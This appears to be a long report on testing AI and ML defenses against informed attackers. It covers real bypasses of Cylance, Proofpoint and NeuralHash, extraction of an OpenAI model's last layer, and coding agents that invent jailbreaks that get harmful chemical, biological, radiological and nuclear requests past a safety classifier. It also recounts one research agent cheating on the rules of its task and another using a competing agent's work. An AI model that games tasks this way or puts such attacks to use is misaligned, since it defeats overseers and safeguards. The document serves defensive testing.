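One of the researchers told a reporter that the project, including writing the article, took about a week (SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). Their method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's own tests found a 50 percent success rate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both Cylance's figure and a rate of about 85 percent, and concludes that an attacker would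 need little effort at either rate.

Skylight Cyber published its findings on July 18 without warning Cylance first, and Cylance released an automatic fix by July 21. The fix removed the properties that attackers could most easily manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published attack but thought the remaining properties would almost certainly allow others. On September 7, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it could not check whether the business edition was fixed.

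The two researchers wanted to study a product that relied almost entirely on AI, and chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They also tried to get software from its competitor CrowdStrike but found that harder. Restricting access therefore helped CrowdStrike, at least against researchers who could choose another target. A criminal who wanted to break into a company that used CrowdStrike would have had more reason to persist.

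### A spam filter that published its scores

Proofpoint's email filter ran on servers, so outsiders could not take it apart as they had Cylance's software. But it wrote spam scores into the hidden headers of messages. Researchers used these scores to train a copy of the scoring model, then studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered a message's score. They presented the work at a conference in 2019. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they used these findings to get past the live system.

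MITRE's official vulnerability record, *CVE-2019-20634*, describes the danger as an attacker writing malicious emails that receive better scores. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the company's email protection product were affected but rated the problem as minor. The company explained that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the copied score was only an intermediate result. Most customers also used a newer system that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time, which the researchers' method could not copy.

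Outsiders could obtain scores from the bounce messages that some mail servers sent when an email was addressed to someone who did not exist. Proofpoint advised customers to reject such emails earlier and said they could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

Proofpoint did not report how long the copying took. Its defense of the product is plausible, since a copied model becomes less useful as the original changes, but frequent updates don't necessarily remove a weakness. New rules for this week's spam may leave the model's general tendencies largely unchanged. The company also had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor.

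### Apple's image matcher and OpenAI's last layer

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among pictures iPhone users uploaded to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each picture into a short code, so that slightly different copies would get the same code. Apple described the design publicly but did not publish the network's parameters.

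Apple had installed a version of NeuralHash on its devices the previous December. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted it and published a way for others to run it. People soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code, which meant someone might be able to make an innocent picture look like a match.

Apple replied that this was not the final version. It also planned to check matches with a second network kept on its servers, and then have people review them. So Apple had not relied on keeping the phone's network secret, but it did rely on attackers being unable to study the one on its servers. It postponed the plan in September and later abandoned it after objections, mostly about privacy, so nobody learned how well the second check would have worked.

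A model that never leaves its owner's servers can also reveal some of its parameters. In 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues described such an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, by giving a score to every one in its vocabulary. In its last step, it calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

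z = Wg,

where g is the list of h internal numbers, W is a fixed matrix of parameters, and z contains the tens of thousands of scores. Different prompts produce different lists g, but every z is a combination of the same h columns of W. An attacker who collects the scores for enough prompts will find that only h of the resulting lists are independent of one another. This reveals h, and the lists also determine W, except for the choice of coordinates in which the model expresses its internal numbers.

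The researchers recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada (h = 1,024) and Babbage (h = 2,048), for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had kept these details of Ada and Babbage secret for about three years, since it began offering the models in 2020. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder.

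The attack shows that an interface designed for ordinary customers can reveal parameters that the model's owner thought were safe. But the layer is only a small part of the model, and someone who has only that layer can't run the model or calculate its gradients, so the attack isn't evidence that outsiders can obtain everything that perfect-knowledge evaluation gives an attacker.

### How representative the cases are

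These cases can't be used to estimate how often secrets leak. Researchers who take apart a product and find no weakness have little to publish, and Skylight Cyber probably would not have written about a detector it could not fool. Criminals who find a weakness have good reason to keep quiet about it. Researchers and hobbyists made all four disclosures, which shows that outsiders can learn such secrets but not how often criminals try.

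Criminals may not have to work out an attack themselves, so the typical attacker's lack of skill is reassuring only until someone more skilled publishes a method. Skylight Cyber eventually published the text that fooled Cylance's detector while, by Skylight's account, the home edition was still vulnerable. After that, criminals could use the weakness without understanding the neural network.

AI has also made this kind of analysis faster. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reported on tests at TrustedSec, a security consultancy, of five commercial products that protect individual computers. Work that had taken skilled people weeks took days with language models. The models mapped the software and compared versions, while people checked the results. Elze added that attackers can often get copies of such products from university download sites, customer trials or public file collections,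 even when the manufacturer refuses to sell to researchers.

Elze did not publish detailed measurements, and a security consultancy benefits when customers worry about their defenses. But a reduction from weeks to days, even if only approximate, matters for a company that relies on changing its secrets. For example, if a company replaces its detection rules every four weeks and the time attackers need to work them out falls from three weeks to three days, the share of time the rules are secret falls from 75 percent to about 11 percent.

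Manufacturers can use the same AI models to look for weaknesses, and they have the advantage of the source code. But Elze was concerned that they take weeks or months to test a fix and deliver it to every customer, while an attacker can exploit a weakness within days of finding it.

### When a weaker attacker is a reasonable assumption

A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper accepted that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge but asked them to separate two kinds of defense. Some hold up when an attacker can only send queries, which the reviewer considered a reasonable threat model. Others work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing, which the reviewer considered unreasonable. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that the distinction was legitimate, but still thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker lacked perfect knowledge, if the threat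 it addressed was likely to occur.

A company can check whether its limits on access work, but it has much less control over what attackers learn from former employees, patents or one another. In a sensible intermediate test, the attacker would know how the defense works but not its parameters, and would face the real query limit. PubDef was designed for an attacker much like this.

A query limit has to be low enough to stop attacks. The search attack on Google's Model Armor needed a median of 22 queries when it succeeded, so a limit of 1,000 would hardly have affected it. A company relying on a limit also has to stop attackers from opening new accounts or practicing on a similar system elsewhere. The case for assuming a weaker attacker is strongest when each failed attempt makes the next one much harder, as when a bank freezes an account after one suspicious payment and requires proof of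 identity to open another.

Fast repairs can also justify it, if the company notices the attacks. People complain about spam, so a spam filter's operator soon learns of a new trick and can respond before it does much harm. The theft of a document may go unnoticed, so an attacker could use the same weakness for months, however quickly the company could have repaired it.

Low stakes are another good reason to use a defense that attackers can fool. Gilmer and colleagues observed that companies often use statistical malware detectors knowing that a determined attacker could fool them. For example, a detector may sort files so that human analysts see the most suspicious ones first. An attacker who fools it gains little, and the detector still saves the analysts time.

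How much rare, informed attackers matter depends on the harm they can do. Suppose a company's filter faces 100,000 attacks, 100 of them from people who have studied it. If uninformed attacks succeed 2 percent of the time and informed ones 80 percent, there are 1,998 uninformed successes and 80 informed ones. If every success does the same harm, informed attackers cause about 4 percent of the total, and the company may reasonably concentrate on uninformed ones. If each informed success does 1,000 times as much harm as an uninformed one, informed attackers cause nearly 98 percent of the total.

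A company may therefore need different tests for different risks. A chat service could test its insult filter against the tricks its users try, and repair it when they find new ones. It should assume a much better informed attacker for a filter meant to prevent help with biological weapons, because one success could cause a disaster that no later repair would undo.

For some deployments, it is hard to justify assuming that attackers have less than full knowledge. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a white-box attack, and the developer can't limit queries or recall the copies. Software on users' devices is nearly as exposed, as Cylance and Apple found. Encryption and complicated code can delay an attacker, but Skylight Cyber got through both in only a week, before language models could help with such work.

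A company that tests against a weaker attacker should also repeat the test when conditions change. A model that is safe enough behind a strict query limit may no longer be safe enough after the company raises the limit for paying customers, shows them the model's scores, or puts a copy of the model on their phones.

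## What perfect-knowledge evaluation costs

Even a company that expects informed attackers may say it can't afford to test for them. An attack designed for one defense takes expert time, computing power and sometimes a large group of people, and the company may have to repeat the work whenever it changes the defense or the model behind it. Telling testers how a defense works costs almost nothing, but finding the best attack that this knowledge makes possible is expensive.

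### Expert time, computing and prize money

For each of the thirteen defenses they re-tested, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and then the source code, looking for reasons the defense might fail. They then wrote a formula for the attack program to optimize, chose an optimization method, and revised both after each failure. Every defense needed a different approach, so they thought nobody could automate the work. But they used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, so most of the work was skilled thinking.

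They also had the source code of all thirteen defenses. Getting other people's code to run can take a lot of work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for image defenses on which to test AI agents. They found 211 sufficiently varied papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. Most of the remaining code still failed after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. A company that tests its own defense avoids this work.

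Attacks on language models need less code but a lot of computing. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used could take up to 800 runs for each of 80 cases, or 64,000 runs for one defense on one model. They tested four models, each with seven different defenses and with none, so the limit for the whole experiment was about two million runs. The actual number was much lower, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. A standard gradient-based attack is far more demanding, taking 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

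The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes, or $500 for each of its 40 challenges. The winner received $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful injection in a challenge received $200. The organizers also had to build the website, pay for the agents' computing, and find people to judge appeals when the automatic scoring went wrong. Most of the more than 500 participants won nothing. If the participants spent an average of five hours each, the prizes came to about $8 an hour, much less than a company would pay security experts.

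### Leaving informed attackers for later

Some researchers postpone the hardest test because of the resources it requires. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether someone can make the grader give a bad answer a high score. Their testing program, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defenses and 13 models. Testing every combination would take 1,560 experiments, and they acknowledge that a full evaluation requires considerable resources.

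They did not assume that the attacker knows the defense. They left attacks designed for a particular defense to future work, although they considered such attacks especially relevant to deployed systems whose defenses stay the same. They ran the eight defenses themselves, so they already had all the knowledge these attacks require, but they would still have had to design and tune an attack for each defense.

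Li and colleagues found that, without a defense, attacks on the grading of translations succeeded about 60 percent of the time. The most effective defense, which breaks the text into different tokens, reduced the success rate to 17 percent but preserved only 30 percent of the grader's normal behavior. Asking another language model to look for attacks reduced the success rate to 27 percent and let through two-thirds of the harmless answers. They concluded that this second defense offered the best balance, but that may not hold against attackers who design their answers to get past it.

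In one of their examples, existing attacks barely changed the scores given by a commercial grading service from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then used the service's scores to revise a flawed answer, and added irrelevant text to make it longer. The overall score varied from about 4 to about 8 out of 10 depending on the length, although the flaws remained. A single answer can't provide a success rate, but this one suggests that testing only with existing attacks can miss a weakness.

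### Agents that attack image defenses

The main reply to the objection about cost is that AI agents can now do much of the work. AutoAdvExBench gave agents the code of 75 image defenses, 51 from research projects and 24 from an online course that used versions of published defenses rewritten to be easy to study. An agent broke a defense if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The table includes the higher figures that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

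| Attacker | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the first version of the study, attacking a defense cost between 51 cents and $3.74 in model usage, depending on the model, so attacking all 75 would cost about $280 even with the most expensive model. The agents also needed 24 to 56 hours on a computer with one graphics processor, apparently for all 75 defenses.

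Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages: run the defense, make it possible to calculate a gradient, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed most often at the first stage, which it completed for 31 of the 51 research defenses. It completed the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the release did not have.

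On such problems, programming skill limited the agents. Giving an agent the paper that described a defense did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse. For defenses that researchers had already broken, giving the agent the paper that explained the attack made no significant difference.

Models have become much better programmers since then, so these figures probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. They already weaken Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. As they argued, no fixed program would work against every defense, but an agent can write a different one for each.

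### Agents that invent attack methods

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked coding agents to invent general attack algorithms for language models. The algorithms search for a short string x that, when added to a prompt c, makes the model likely to produce a chosen output t₁, …, t_T. They do this by minimizing

−Σ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the output. The agents started with 33 published methods and their scores. They repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, and used the result to decide what to try next.

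One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether messages violate a safety policy. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The best published method got 47.5 percent of these past the model, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75 and 80 percent past it. An earlier summary of the work gave lower figures, 40 percent for the agent and at most 10 percent for published methods. The exact rates therefore depend on the version of the experiment, but the agent had a large lead in both.

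The final test allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per attack. A graphics processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take about 17 minutes for one attack, or 11 hours for all 40. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, all 40 attacks would cost about $33. The agent's own usage would add to this, but the total is small compared with an expert's salary.

The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, where the goal was to produce random sequences of tokens. On 50 prompt-injection tests, their best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent of the time for the best published method, even after the researchers tuned its settings with a standard program.

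Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should, at a minimum, withstand attacks developed this way. This seems reasonable when testers have the model's parameters, which all these methods require. But the agents did not study MetaSecAlign, so the result against it came from a better general method. That result shows that strong attacks now take less effort to develop, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can read a description of an unfamiliar defense and find its particular weakness.

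The agents also depended heavily on human work. They mostly combined and tuned published methods, and rarely produced anything new. In one comparison, where lower scores are better, Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 with the full collection of methods. It scored 2.12 when it started with only one method, even though it could search the Internet. No such collection may exist for a new kind of defense.

Someone also has to supervise the agents. In one run, the agent ran out of legitimate ideas and began to cheat, for example by making the string longer than the rules allowed. Its score improved during development, but its attacks did not work better on new requests. Another agent found a competing agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

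### Testing after every update

A defense that passes a test may fail a month later because the company has updated the model. *Agent Hacks Agents*, by Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), tries to make repeated testing less wasteful. Most automated tests save a list of attacks that worked. If an old attack fails on the new version, testers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack just needs different wording.

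The system also records why an attack worked, which condition made it possible, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. In one such attack, an agent might make a series of harmless-looking edits to a configuration file that together remove a security check. The system records its explanation before it tries an attack and keeps it only after repeated confirmation. Testers can then check whether the same condition still exists after an update.

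Mao and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but ran them on three Chinese models. After a discovery period, the system got one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. It succeeded 47 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best competing method. The table compares the system with reusing the attacks published with each set of test cases.

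| Test cases | Claude Code, published attacks | Claude Code, new system | Codex, published attacks | Codex, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 65.2% | 77.4% | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| AgentDyn | 10.7% | 25.0% | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| DTap | 48.6% | 47.6% | 37.1% | 36.7% |

On DTap, the new system did no better than the published attacks, which an AI agent had also devised. A tester with little money should therefore try good existing attacks first. On the other two sets, the system found weaknesses that the existing attacks missed.

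Discovery took between 28 and 100 attempts for each combination of agent, model and test set, and 1,228 in total. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and ten minutes. At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, 100 attempts would cost at most $75 and take less than 17 hours, though the research agents' own usage could add to this.

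The explanations also suggest repairs. Removing the conditions the system had identified lowered the success rate on AgentHazard by 41 percentage points, 14 points more than the best general-purpose defense did. An attacker who studied the repairs might still find a way around them.

The attacker could see the agent's tools and any exposed files but not its private instructions or safety rules, so this was not a perfect-knowledge evaluation. A company that runs such a system on its own product could supply those instructions and rules at almost no extra cost.

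### What a cheap test shows

Attackers can use the same tools. In the Claudini experiments, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced attack methods about as good as those from Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's best method also succeeded every time against the large MetaSecAlign model. An attacker can run an open-weight model privately, without an AI company noticing and closing their account.

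The cost of a successful test is a rough estimate of what an attack would cost someone with the same access. If a company's testers find a working attack for $100, informed attackers can afford to find it too, so the price of testing is a poor reason to ignore them. A successful test that takes $50,000 and six months shows that the defense will deter people who have less to gain.

An unsuccessful test is harder to interpret, because a better attack might have succeeded. The agents in AutoAdvExBench failed against most research defenses, including some that people had already broken. If such an agent fails against a new defense, the company should check whether the agent got the code to run. It can also run the agent with the defense removed, or replaced with a version that has a known weakness. If the agent still fails, the problem is in the test.

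### Testing in private

A company can get informed testing without publishing its defense, and several large developers do at least some of this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests successive versions of Gemini with attacks that adapt to the defense. Gemini can access a user's private data and also has to process material from strangers. SecurityWeek reported that adapting the attacks on Gemini 2.0 raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Adapting them did not help in the other eight, but the company could not have known in advance which cases those would be.

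The work Google put into finding attacks also produced training data for Gemini 2.5. An automated attacker generated prompt injections designed to obtain sensitive information, and engineers trained the model to ignore them and follow the user's request.

Google tests its AI systems against attackers with different levels of access. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one simulated attacker that sees only the text the system produces, not the probabilities behind it, which is closer to an ordinary customer's access. For its Workspace products, which include Gmail, Google also employs specialist human testers and collects attacks found by outsiders.

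Government testers are another source of expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work began with consultations and grew into ongoing testing, and the institutes had access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. They brought knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis that a company would otherwise have to hire. UK AISI says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers improve their security.

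Testers who see a system before its release can find weaknesses while the developer can still redesign the system. Inside information can also lead testers to attacks they would otherwise be unlikely to try, as happened when the attacking model had information about MELON's second run.

Outsiders can't check private testing, so they have to trust the developer's account of what the testers knew, how long they worked and what they found. A developer can make that account more credible by publishing these facts while keeping the details of the defense secret.

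### A small team's budget

Suppose three programmers have built an email assistant on a commercial language model. It can read messages and send replies, and they have added a filter to catch prompt injections. They have a week and $3,000 for testing. Each run costs 10 cents, including any attacking model. They choose 30 tasks in which a successful attacker could do real harm, such as forwarding private messages to a stranger.

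| Test, in order | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published injections, with and without the filter | 30 tasks × 20 injections × 2 | $120 |
| The programmers' own attacks | One day | Staff time |
| Automated search with two attacking models | 30 tasks × 200 attempts × 2 | $1,200 |
| Outside tester | Two days at $800 | $1,600 |
| Total | | $2,920 |

The team starts with published injections because they are cheap and may reveal an obvious problem. It must also run them without the filter, because the underlying model may already resist them. If the filter lets many of the injections through, the team should fix it before paying for anything else.

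Next the programmers spend a day attacking their own filter. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to researchers because the people who invent a defense are often best able to find its weaknesses. The programmers know, for example, that their filter reads only the first 2,000 words of a message, so they can put an injection after that point.

The automated search should run for many rounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested language models in 21 scenarios and found that attackers succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, but 8.3 to 19 percent when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them alone, so adding a second attacking model may be a better use of a fixed budget than a longer search. The team allows 200 attempts per task because the search by Nasr and colleagues seldom improved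 much beyond that. Allowing 800 would raise the cost of this test from $1,200 to $4,800.

The team brings in the outside tester last, after the easy problems are fixed. Under a confidentiality agreement, it gives the tester the filter's code and instructions, the score the filter assigns to each message, and the attacks that have already worked. The tester should also be able to turn the filter off, to see whether an attack fails because of the filter or the model. The team withholds customers' emails and the passwords to the live service, and provides a test account of invented messages.

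Suppose the search succeeds on 3 of the 30 tasks with the filter and on 24 without it, and the outside tester finds nothing more. The team could then write: "Attackers who knew our filter's design and code succeeded on 3 of 30 tasks, compared with 24 without the filter. They had up to 400 automated attempts per task, and one outside expert spent two days on the system." Customers would learn much more from this than from a claim that the filter blocks 90 percent of attacks.

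If nobody succeeds on any of the 30 tasks, the team still can't claim that the filter is unbreakable. With a true success rate of p, the probability of 30 failures in 30 independent tasks is (1 − p)³⁰. This is 5 percent when p is about 9.5 percent, so zero successes is compatible with a success rate of almost 10 percent for the same attack on similar tasks. The result also doesn't show how well a better attack would do.

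The team might have the resources for only the first test. If the filter stopped 570 of the 600 published injections, the team could honestly claim: "Our filter stopped 95 percent of 600 published prompt injections. We have not tested it against attackers who know how it works." The team should also report the result without the filter. If the assistant resisted 560 of the injections on its own, the filter added only 10.

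When the programmers change the filter or the underlying model, they can rerun the attacks that worked before for a few dollars. They should also record why each attack worked, so that they can write new versions if the old wording fails. After a large change, they also need to repeat the search. Until they do, any claim they publish should name the version they tested.
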